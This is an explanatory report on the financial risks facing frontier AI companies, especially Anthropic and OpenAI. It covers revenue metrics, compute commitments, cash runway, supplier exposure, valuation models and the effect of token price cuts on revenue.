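# How the revenue of frontier AI companies could collapse: price competition, technical plateaus and limits on chips and electricity

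## What would count as a collapse of AI revenue?

Frontier AI companies train and sell the most capable artificial intelligence models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Their main products are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write software and do long office tasks. The business is young and has grown very fast. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $4.6 billion, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, which draws on the prospectus Anthropic filed before its stock-market listing in November 2026. The company took in more than three times that amount in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

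People who expect this growth to reverse may mean that customers will stop paying, that the companies will never make a profit, or that their shares will crash. Here, a revenue collapse means a fall of at least half in the combined annual revenue of the frontier AI companies within two years. A stall means a year or more in which that combined revenue barely grows.

### What the companies sell and what they pay for

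Most of the income comes from selling access, a term from *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026). Individuals can subscribe, which for Claude costs $20 a month, or $100 to $200 for heavy users. Employers can buy seats for their staff, from $20 per person per month. Software developers connect their own programs to the model through an API (application programming interface, a channel by which one program sends requests to another) and mostly pay for what they use.

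AI companies meter usage in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. They charge more for the tokens a model writes than for the tokens a customer sends in. Sacra lists Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model at $4 per million tokens in and $20 per million out. If the model reads 200,000 tokens of a firm's code and writes 20,000 tokens of corrections, the customer pays 80 cents for the reading and 40 cents for the writing, or $1.20 in total. The same task would cost 60 cents with Sonnet 5.5, assuming it used the same number of tokens.

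Metered use brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the other 21%. Revenue could fall quickly because metered customers can cut back without waiting for a contract to expire. Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, describes the revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". According to Sacra, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September, less than its sales in the previous three months.

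OpenAI also sells advertising inside ChatGPT. Peterson treats advertising, royalties, fees for completed results and stakes in other businesses as separate from selling access.

Computing is the largest cost for AI companies. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and its cost rises and falls with use. Companies also pay for researchers and for training the next model before that model brings in any revenue. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, before research and training. If the $1.20 job above takes 50 cents of computing, its gross margin is 58%.

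Outsiders cannot easily work out the real gross margin. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, which left 42% of its revenue. Sacra points out that this spending covers more than serving customers, so it does not establish a gross margin. The share of revenue left after inference alone is higher than 42%, by an unknown amount.

Frontier AI companies commit to two kinds of payment well before they make the sales to cover them. The first is capital spending on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment. A company that pays $5 billion for chips it expects to use for five years spends the cash at once, but its accounts may show a cost of only $1 billion a year, so it can report a profit while its bank balance shrinks. The second is rent for computing capacity under long contracts, many of which oblige the companies to pay whether or not they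 use it. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

Claude is a closed model, which customers can reach only through Anthropic or partners such as Amazon's cloud service. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is an open-weight model. Moonshot published its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that others can run the model on their own or rented machines. The American firm Fireworks runs it and sells access.

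### Why annualized revenue can mislead

Companies growing this fast often quote annualized revenue, or run rate, which is the current month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year. A company that sold $1 billion in November has annualized revenue of $12 billion, even if it has only been in business for two months.

Anthropic uses a more elaborate formula, which multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). On October 31 this gave about $81 billion. Multiplying the third quarter's revenue by four gives about $68 billion. Based on Sacra's figures, the revenue Anthropic actually recorded over the twelve months to the end of September was only about $35 billion. All three numbers are right, but they differ because sales were growing. The pace of sales rose by about a fifth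 between mid-August, the middle of the third quarter, and mid-October, the middle of the 28-day window.

Anthropic cautions that its run-rate figure is not a forecast, that no outsider has verified it, that holidays can affect it, and that it can include money from customers the company later finds to be breaking its rules. The company also expects run-rate growth to slow, possibly sharply.

A short window can badly distort an annualized revenue figure, for example by including a shopping day that comes only once a year. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put the ChatGPT advertising business at a $3 billion annualized rate after Cyber Monday, November 30. The rate was $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

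Comparing companies is harder still. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes OpenAI's figure as income from active subscriptions plus a year's usage projected from recent data, but OpenAI declined to tell *Fortune* how it calculates the figure. Peterson adds that companies seem to differ in how they count sales made through cloud partners. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, one developer may report $100 (gross) and another $80 (net).

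Full-year totals have the opposite fault of reflecting changes late. If a company's monthly sales climb steadily from $1 billion to $4 billion over one year and then stay flat, its revenue is about $30 billion in the first year and $48 billion in the second. It can report annual growth of 60% for a year in which its monthly sales did not grow.

### The latest figures

Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.555 billion in the second quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier, according to the company filing cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. The dollar increase also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, so the slowdown is more than the usual effect of growing from a larger base. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions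 claims that customers use less in the summer quarter, and expected growth to pick up again afterwards. Ehsan calculates that the October run rate was up roughly 14% in a month, which fits that expectation.

OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion. That was about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below its internal expectations, according to anonymous *Wall Street Journal* sources cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Two flat months do not yet meet the definition of a stall given above, and the sources attribute the lack of growth at least partly to a poorly received model.

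The two companies' revenues add up to about $131 billion a year, but this total is rough because the figures have different dates and methods. Google is harder to include because it builds Gemini into its search engine and office software, so much of the revenue from its models is mixed with other sales.

A fall of half in annual revenue is a demanding threshold for companies at this stage. If Anthropic merely holds October's pace through December, its 2026 revenue will be about $53 billion. To meet the threshold, its 2027 revenue would have to fall to about $27 billion, a third of the October run rate. If its monthly sales instead dropped by half and stayed there for all of 2027, its annual revenue would fall by only about a quarter. Most people would call that a disaster for the company, but it would be well short of a collapse as defined here.

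### Four outcomes that need not come together

Larch is an invented company with revenue of $10 billion, total running costs of $9 billion and shares worth $100 billion. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after all running costs, including research and staff, is 10%. Each row below the first shows a different possible next year.

| Larch's year | Revenue | Costs | Operating margin | Value of shares |
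|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10bn | $9bn | 10% | $100bn |
| Fall in revenue | $5bn | $4.5bn | 10% | $100bn |
| Stall | $10bn | $9bn | 10% | $100bn |
| Loss of margin | $15bn | $15bn | 0% | $100bn |
| Fall in share price | $15bn | $13.5bn | 10% | $50bn |

When revenue falls, Larch keeps its margin only if it cuts costs just as fast, which long computing contracts would make difficult. Its shares hold their value only if investors saw the fall coming and still expect a recovery. In the stall, nothing changes, including the share price, because investors had not counted on growth. In the third case, Larch's revenue rises by half but its spending on computing rises by more than that increase, and shareholders accept this because they expect the spending to pay off. In the last case, the business does well but its shares lose half their value, perhaps because investors had hoped for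 revenue of $20 billion.

Milder versions of the last two have already happened. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, but its operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). On December 4, after the news about OpenAI's sales, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, fell 12%, while Anthropic's were roughly flat. Forlini notes that a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive the day before had also unsettled investors.

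Share prices can move this freely because they depend mostly on cash expected far in the future. Peterson calculated what OpenAI and Anthropic would have to earn to justify the prices investors paid in the spring of 2026. In his main case, about three quarters of the value comes from cash the companies would generate more than ten years from now. The result also depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly return that investors require. OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion of revenue in the tenth year at a rate of 15%, but $571 billion at 10%. A change in the return investors require could therefore move share prices even if the companies kept all their customers.

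The headline net loss is a poor guide to any of the four. Anthropic's net loss in the third quarter was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that was a non-cash charge, mainly because notes convertible into its shares had become more valuable. Mowshowitz makes the same point about the first half, when the rising value of Anthropic's shares added to its reported loss of $80 billion, while its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion.

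### Where each threat acts

For metered sales, revenue is the product of three quantities:

**revenue = tasks served × tokens per task × price per token**

Suppose a company serves a billion tasks a month, each using 100,000 tokens, at an average price of $5 per million tokens. Each task costs the customer 50 cents, and the company takes in $500 million a month. If a rival forces the price down to $2.50 and use stays the same, revenue drops to $250 million. The company must then sell twice as many tokens to get back to $500 million. Some of that increase may come from longer tasks. If each task uses 150,000 tokens, the company needs a third more tasks to make up the rest.

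In Anthropic's third quarter, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, according to Nolan. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so heavier use and other factors must have added about $6 billion.

The formula fits subscriptions less neatly. A subscriber who pays $20 and uses 10 million tokens in a month pays $2 per million. If she doubles her use, she pays $1 per million, and the company still earns $20 while its computing bill for her roughly doubles. Heavy use under a flat fee therefore threatens margin before it threatens revenue. The formula doesn't apply to advertising, because the advertiser pays and the user's tokens are only a cost.

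Competition first lowers prices. It also moves tasks from one seller to another, which reduces the frontier companies' combined revenue only if the tasks go to a seller outside the group. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, shifted much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. That hurts Anthropic but leaves the combined revenue about the same. If a customer switches to Kimi K3 running on Fireworks' machines instead, the combined revenue falls.

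If technical progress halted, AI models would not become able to do new kinds of work, so demand for them would grow more slowly. Rivals would also have time to catch up with the leader and undercut its prices.

A shortage of chips or electricity limits how much a company can sell, because without spare machines it cannot serve more tasks, even if customers are waiting. But scarcity also tends to hold prices up, so revenue is more likely to stall, or margins to shrink, than revenue is to collapse. Anthropic's margin suffered in the third quarter, when it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, at prices well above those of its multi-year contracts. Rijo quotes the company calling this a primary reason for its $567 million operating loss that quarter, despite record sales.

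## How large a shortfall could the companies survive?

At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the risks of ordering computing capacity years ahead of sales. The company may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little, and may not earn enough to pay for the capacity if it orders too much. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he said Anthropic plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, meaning there is only about a one in ten chance of a worse result.

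Because the companies order computing so far ahead, a stall in sales can do as much damage as a collapse. Suppose a company with sales of $50 billion a year commits to buying $40 billion of computing next year and $100 billion the year after, because it expects its sales to triple. If sales stay at $50 billion, they will fall $50 billion short of its computing bill in the second year, even though no customer has left and nothing is wrong with the product. A company with a steady computing bill of $50 billion a year would have to lose every customer to face the same shortfall.

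Most of Anthropic's customers make no such promises to the company. It has been trying to change this by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that agree to a minimum spend over several years, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments, up from $895.4 billion in the amended prospectus of November 2, follow this schedule, based on EconoTimes' figures:

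| Period | Committed payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $71bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449bn | $30bn |

The bill therefore rises by about two thirds after the first year and drops after 2030, unless Anthropic signs more contracts, which it almost certainly will. The total also excludes $150 billion to $175 billion in agreements without a fixed price, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

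Anthropic may never have to pay some of this money. Contracts worth $213.8 billion of the November 2 total either include a right to terminate or depend on conditions such as the supplier finding finance, a site and official permits. The other $682 billion, or 76%, has no such terms. Most of the payments that might be avoided also fall after the first year, which includes only $4.3 billion of them. And the conditions on suppliers would do little to help Anthropic if the suppliers met them but Anthropic had too few customers.

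The firmest spending commitments are to the three largest cloud companies. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, Amazon $110.0 billion by April 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion by June 2033. Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the Google and Amazon deals contain a "true-up", which means Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum. Anthropic can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. The Microsoft contract is a little looser because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

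Anthropic held $95.6 billion of cash and $36.3 billion of short-term investments at the end of September, and it could borrow another $14.8 billion under existing credit lines. That is about twice the first year's payments, not counting revenue or money from the November share sale.

### When would the cash run out?

A rough calculation shows how long this cushion would last if Anthropic's sales stopped growing. It keeps revenue at October's annualized $81 billion and committed payments on the schedule above. It also assumes that the company buys no other computing, raises no money, and spends $20 billion a year on everything else. The $20 billion is a guess based on the third quarter, when operating costs apart from computing came to about $7.7 billion. Rijo lists $2.0 billion of that as a non-cash charge for matching donations, and part of the rest was pay in shares, which also uses no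 cash.

In the first year, the company takes in $81 billion and pays out $91 billion, so its $132 billion falls to $122 billion. From October 2027 it pays out $137 billion a year, $56 billion more than it takes in. After two years at that rate it has $10 billion left, which lasts until about December 2029.

The November share sale raised $81 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, 2026). Some of that may have gone to existing shareholders, who are listed among the sellers on the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The last column below assumes that the company received all of it.

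| Annual revenue from October 2026 | Yearly loss of cash after September 2027 | $132bn lasts until | $213bn lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $81bn | $56bn | Late 2029 | Beyond 2030 |
| Drops to $61bn | $76bn | Early 2029 | Early 2030 |
| Drops to $40bn | $97bn | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |

With just the cash it held in September, Anthropic would run out only about a year and a half sooner if its revenue halved. To stop losing cash, it would need $137 billion of revenue a year, about 70% more than its annual pace in October. That would be a large increase for most companies, but Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter alone.

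With the money from the share sale, the company would have about $21 billion left at the end of 2030, just as the payments it has already signed for drop off. That balance excludes additional Google chips for 2028 to 2031, which Sean lists among the agreements without a fixed price, at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. The chips would cost more than $30 billion a year, enough to use up the company's cash before the end of 2030.

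### What would go first

A company in this position would start cutting long before the money ran out. The easiest cut is computing rented at short notice, because the company can let the contracts expire. Those contracts made up about half of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter. But the calculation above already assumes Anthropic has stopped buying this capacity, so dropping it would not close the gap.

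The companies would next cancel contracts that allow early exit. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites one from SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters of machines until May 2029, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Cancelling would save Anthropic up to $15 billion a year.

Cutting staff and marketing would help much less. If Anthropic cut a quarter of the $20 billion assumed above, it would save $5 billion a year against a gap of $56 billion.

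That leaves research and training to cut. Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. Computing for research and future models cost several times as much, so in principle Anthropic could cut a lot. But if it has to pay for the machines anyway, cancelling a training run saves almost nothing. The machines could serve customers instead, but in a stall there are no extra customers to serve. Anthropic would save money later, when it needs fewer new contracts.

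Cutting research also puts future revenue at risk. OpenAI's flat autumn followed one poorly received model, and a company that skipped a generation of models could expect worse. So frontier companies would probably give up future capacity before they gave up the next training run, and that would pass the shortfall on to their suppliers.

### OpenAI needs new money sooner

OpenAI is in a weaker position than Anthropic because it already spends far more cash than it takes in. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $13.5 billion, which Landymore notes is more than Anthropic's total operating losses to date.

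Investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI in March 2026. If the company uses $85 billion over 2026 and 2027, it will start 2028 with about $37 billion of that money, plus whatever it held before. This is consistent with *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026), which reports that the company expects the March money could run out as early as 2028. OpenAI plans to list on the stock market in the first half of 2027.

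The longer plan depends even more on outside money. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. In a July presentation, the figure was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The same presentation included a projected total free-cash-flow deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. Free cash flow is the money left after running costs, taxes and investment, so OpenAI would have to cover the deficit from its savings, investors or lenders.

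The projection assumes revenue of about $840 billion over the five years, slightly less than the cost of computing alone. Even a small shortfall in revenue would therefore widen the deficit considerably. If revenue were 10% lower and spending stayed the same, the deficit would grow by $84 billion, or 30%. If OpenAI earned the $36 billion it expected for 2026 and then $50 billion in each of the next four years, it would take in $236 billion, and the deficit would more than triple to about $880 billion. Investors seem very unlikely to cover that, so OpenAI would have to abandon much of the plan.

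Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments through 2030 at $750 billion. It is unclear how much of this OpenAI could abandon, because it filed its draft prospectus confidentially and there is no public breakdown like Anthropic's of which contracts it could cancel.

Raising money has already become harder. In September OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion. It has since cut the target to $20 billion, and by November 6 it had raised only about $11 billion. Landymore, citing the *Financial Times*, says investors are unhappy with how fast the company spends and how little it explains about its finances. In September it told them its annualized revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure they had heard a month earlier. An adviser to wealthy investors said no client was interested.

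Anthropic could probably survive two or three years of flat revenue on money it already has, while OpenAI would need more money from investors during those years, when they would be least willing to provide it. This doesn't mean that OpenAI is about to fail. It can still raise $11 billion in a bad autumn, and it has options such as selling shares at a lower price.

### How a shortfall would reach suppliers and lenders

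A shortfall would affect cloud companies first, through their order books. Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of contracted future sales of roughly $578 billion at the end of September, and Anthropic's minimum makes up about 19% of that. The true-up protects this money as long as Anthropic can pay. But a struggling customer would stop signing new contracts, so Amazon's growth would slow even if it collected everything it was owed. If the customer could not pay, Amazon would also be left with the data centres it had built for that customer.

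The cloud companies would then order fewer chips. They could do so well before any AI company missed a payment, because they order for the demand they expect in a year or two. Investors react even sooner. According to *“钱”途未卜？* (卓 and 陈, 2026), the sell-off that followed the news about OpenAI's sales on December 4 spread beyond Nvidia and CoreWeave to the chipmakers Micron, Broadcom and Intel, and to energy companies and contractors that build data centres. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly technology shares, lost 2.4%.

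Several suppliers have invested in their own customers, so in a shortfall they could lose both sales and the value of their stakes. When Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to Amazon in April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* describes a similar arrangement from November 2025, in which Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

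Critics call such deals circular. Amazon buys shares in Anthropic, Anthropic spends the money on renting Amazon's machines, and Amazon reports the rent as revenue, although no outside customer has paid for anything. But this can't explain most of the spending, because even if Amazon invests the full $25 billion, that is less than a quarter of the $110 billion Anthropic owes it. The rest must come from customers or other investors. Still, if Anthropic's sales stalled, Amazon could lose future orders and see its shares in Anthropic fall in value at the same time, just when Anthropic most wanted a new investment.

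A shortfall could also reach lenders indirectly. In one large deal, a special-purpose vehicle (a company that exists only to own certain assets) borrows money, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes roughly $36 billion of debt that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been selling to other investors. According to capefearadvisors, the vehicle carries about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which makes chips with Google, has guaranteed $29 billion of it.

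If a shortfall in software sales led Anthropic to stop paying rent on these chips, the vehicle would soon miss its own payments, because it has no other business. Lenders could take the chips, but chips lose value as newer ones arrive, and they would lose it faster if other AI companies were selling theirs too. Broadcom would have to cover the losses on the debt it guaranteed. The holders of the remaining $6 billion or so, who may not have thought of their lending as a bet on Claude, would depend on what the chips sold for.

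Suppliers' financing problems can also affect Anthropic. Radar Digital notes Anthropic's warning that some suppliers need outside finance to buy chips and build data centres. If lenders lost money on one project, they might charge more for the next or refuse to fund it, and Anthropic would then get less capacity or get it late. In a stall that might help Anthropic, because undelivered capacity is one of the few things it can refuse to pay for, but the lack of finance could bankrupt a supplier with a half-built data centre.

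### How much revenue investors are counting on

Companies that spend more than they earn need investors who believe in much larger sales later. A valuation normally starts with a forecast of cash and ends with a price. Peterson ran it in reverse, starting from the price and solving for revenue:

$$\lambda P = \sum_{t=1}^{10} \frac{R_0 (R_{10}/R_0)^{t/10}\, m_t}{(1+r)^t} + q\,\frac{R_{10}\, m_{10}\,(1+g)}{(r-g)(1+r)^{10}}$$

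The left side is the value to explain. *P* is the price of the whole company, which was $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $965 billion for Anthropic in May. The factor *λ* adjusts for the difference between the price of the shares and the value of the business. Peterson sets it to 1, which means no adjustment.

The first term on the right adds up the cash from the next ten years, with *t* counting the years. *R*₀ is annual revenue at the start, $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic, and *R*₁₀ is revenue in year ten, the unknown. Revenue grows by the same percentage every year in between. The cash margin *m*ₜ is the share of revenue left as free cash flow in year *t*, and it rises steadily from −10% at the start to 25% in year ten. The discount rate *r* is 15%. Dividing by (1 + *r*)ᵗ makes later cash count for less, so a dollar in year ten is worth 25 cents today.

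The second term, the terminal value, covers all the cash after year ten, assuming it grows forever at a rate *g* of 2% a year. The multiplier *q* is normally 1, and lowering it shows what happens if the good years don't last.

On these assumptions, OpenAI needs revenue of $1.32 trillion in year ten and Anthropic needs $1.47 trillion, or $2.79 trillion together. OpenAI's revenue would produce $330 billion of free cash flow that year. All its free cash flow after that would be worth 330 × 1.02 ÷ 0.13, or about $2.6 trillion, in year ten. Discounted to today, that is $640 billion, three quarters of the company's price.

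In Peterson's lenient case, with a discount rate of 10% and a final margin of 40%, the combined requirement falls to $733 billion. That is about five and a half times the two companies' current annualized revenue, while $2.79 trillion is about 21 times that revenue. Optimists and pessimists could both cite the model because this range is so wide.

Doubts about the distant future raise the requirement more than a slow start does. If the terminal value is half as large (*q* = 0.5), the two companies need about $4.6 trillion in year ten, 63% more than in the reference case. If instead they generate no positive cash flow for the first six years, they need about $3.1 trillion, 10% more. Peterson also replaced OpenAI's first five years with the $278 billion deficit that OpenAI itself projected, which raised the company's requirement from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion.

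Both companies' sales have grown a lot since the spring, but this does little to lower the year-ten requirement. In Peterson's tests, doubling the starting revenue lowered it by only 2% to 3%, although the companies would not have to grow as fast to meet it. Higher valuations raise the requirement. At those under discussion in early October, $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, the combined requirement in the reference case is $5.37 trillion.

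The model does not predict whether the companies will reach these figures or show what investors believed when they paid. It also leaves out cash balances. It adds good and bad years together as if the companies could always borrow to get through the bad ones, but a company that runs out of cash in year three never reaches year ten. If revenue reaches only $1 trillion instead of $2.79 trillion, investors at these prices may have overpaid badly, but the companies' revenue would still have grown more than sevenfold from today. Failing Peterson's test is therefore a reason to expect lower share prices, but it is little evidence that revenue will fall.

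### Is the gap too large to fill?

The consulting firm Bain estimated in its *Global Technology Report 2025* that funding the computing power needed to meet expected AI demand in 2030 would take $2 trillion in annual revenue. Even if businesses spent what they might save by using AI on more AI, Bain estimated that revenue would fall $800 billion a year short.

This figure covers the whole industry, so it does not measure what OpenAI and Anthropic owe. It also depends on the data centres being built. If the revenue does not appear, companies can build less, and the gap shrinks. But they cannot reduce the commitments they have already signed, so contracts like Anthropic's matter more here than forecasts of demand.

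Ed Zitron, a technology writer and one of the industry's harshest critics, argues that the model companies survive only because investors keep replacing the money they lose, and that much of their suppliers' expected growth depends on promises the model companies cannot keep. In October 2025 he wrote that OpenAI would need $400 billion within twelve months. OpenAI raised far less than that in those twelve months and is still operating, so he was wrong about the timing and probably took the announced plans too literally. His claim that OpenAI depends on investors has held up better, as its autumn fundraising shows.

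It fits Anthropic less well. Mowshowitz points out that the company had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion, so it had used up very little of its investors' money. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic will fail next year, but a weaker one to doubt that it will fail in 2029, because its cash, though large compared with its past losses, is small compared with its future payments.

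The companies could also renegotiate their contracts. A cloud company that forced a large customer into bankruptcy would recover only part of what it was owed and would still have the empty data centre, so it might well accept smaller payments over a longer period. Amazon would have a further reason to be lenient because it is also a shareholder. Anthropic and Google amended their agreement repeatedly between March and October 2026, but the commitment was growing then, and rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in one week. Nobody knows how willing Google would be to reduce it. Lenders to a chip-leasing vehicle would have less to gain from waiting, because their collateral loses value every month.

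Finally, a company could rent its spare machines to someone else. SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI, the maker of the Grok models, already earns $1.25 billion a month by renting computing to Anthropic. Prices currently favour sellers, as Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals show. A company that had ordered too much capacity this year could probably have rented out the excess at a profit, if its contracts allowed it.

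A company that has overestimated its sales can resell its spare computing capacity if other companies are still short of machines. If OpenAI's sales stalled while Anthropic's kept growing, other companies would take much of the capacity OpenAI no longer wanted, and the cloud companies and lenders might lose little. But if demand stalled across the industry, every company would be trying to rent out the same kind of machine at once, and the price would fall just when they needed the money.

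## Do lower prices shrink revenue or enlarge it?

When a company cuts its price, it earns less on each token, but customers usually buy more tokens. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought for each 1% change in price. If a 1% cut leads customers to buy 2% more, the elasticity is −2, though economists often drop the minus sign and call it 2. A small price cut raises revenue if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1.

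Suppose a company sells *q* tokens at price *p*, so its revenue is *pq*. It cuts the price by a fraction *c* and then sells *q*′ tokens. Revenue stays the same if

$$p(1-c)\,q' = pq, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{q'}{q} = \frac{1}{1-c}$$

For revenue to stay the same after a 20% price cut, sales volume must rise to 1.25 times its old level. After a 50% cut it must double, and after an 80% cut it must rise fivefold. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% (Willison, 2026).

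If the elasticity *ε* is the same at every price, cutting the price by a fraction *c* multiplies revenue by (1 − *c*)^(1 − *ε*). The table gives revenue after the cut as a percentage of revenue before it.

| Elasticity | 20% cut | 50% cut | 80% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 71% | 45% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 112% | 141% | 224% |

A hospital that summarises the same number of records every month, whatever the price, has an elasticity of 0. A firm whose engineers spend a fixed budget of $1 million a month on AI has an elasticity of exactly 1, because if prices halve, it buys twice as many tokens for the same total.

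Profit is harder to protect than revenue, because extra tokens cost money to serve. If a million tokens sell for $1 and cost 40 cents to produce, halving the price cuts the gross profit from 60 cents to 10. The company then needs six times the volume to earn the same gross profit, unless its costs also fall, as they often do. OpenAI attributed its July price cuts to engineering work that made serving customers cheaper, some of it done by its own GPT-5.6 Sol model.

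### How fast prices are falling

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cheapest model available at each level of a benchmark index. The price of matching the score of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years, or about 25% a month. The practical saving is probably smaller, because a cheap model with the same score may be worse at work the benchmarks don't test.

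Customers kept moving to better models, so the average price they paid did not fall to a thousandth of what it had been. Throughout 2025 that average was about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. The median token came from a model scoring 0.30 on the index in January and 0.44 by the end of the year.

The average price per token has both risen and fallen in 2026. The web hosting company Vercel runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to models from many developers. Those customers paid almost 20% more per token in May than in April, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). In June they moved a lot of simple work to cheap open-weight models, but the price per token of closed frontier models rose about 12%, so the average price barely changed (Vercel, *Open-weight models surge to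 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026). In July the average price fell 13.6% (Vercel, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026).

| Change from previous month | Tokens | Spending at list prices | Average price per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | +20% | +43% | almost +20% |
| June 2026 | +29% | +27% | about flat |
| July 2026 | +59% | +37% | −13.6% |

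The July fall came entirely from customers' choice of models. If they had kept June's mix, the average price would hardly have changed.

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software to American businesses, has measured a steeper decline. Its customers paid $1.15 per million tokens at the March peak and 68 cents in early September, a drop of 41% (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed this partly to price cuts and partly to customers choosing cheaper models. In November, Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reported a fall of 21% in a single month. In 2025 customers spent all their savings on better models, but they no longer seem to be doing so.

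### Why a job can cost more when tokens cost less

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as search engines. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model reasons, acts, checks the result and corrects itself, using tokens in every round. Later rounds also tend to use more tokens, because the model usually has to reread the whole history each time.

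Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents, and each step adds 2,000 more. If it rereads the whole history at each step, it reads 190,000 tokens over ten steps, although the history it reads at the last step is only 28,000 tokens long. At $4 per million tokens, that costs 76 cents, compared with 4 cents to read the starting material once.

Agents now account for much of the growth in volume. In Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, requests that ended with the model calling a tool made up 31.6% of tokens in October 2025 and 58.9% in April 2026. These were 22.2% of April's requests, so on average each used about five times as many tokens as any other request.

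Weekly volume on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. The average price per token could have fallen by more than 98% over that period without reducing total spending on tokens. Some of the growth came from new customers joining OpenRouter, so the average customer's use grew by less than the total.

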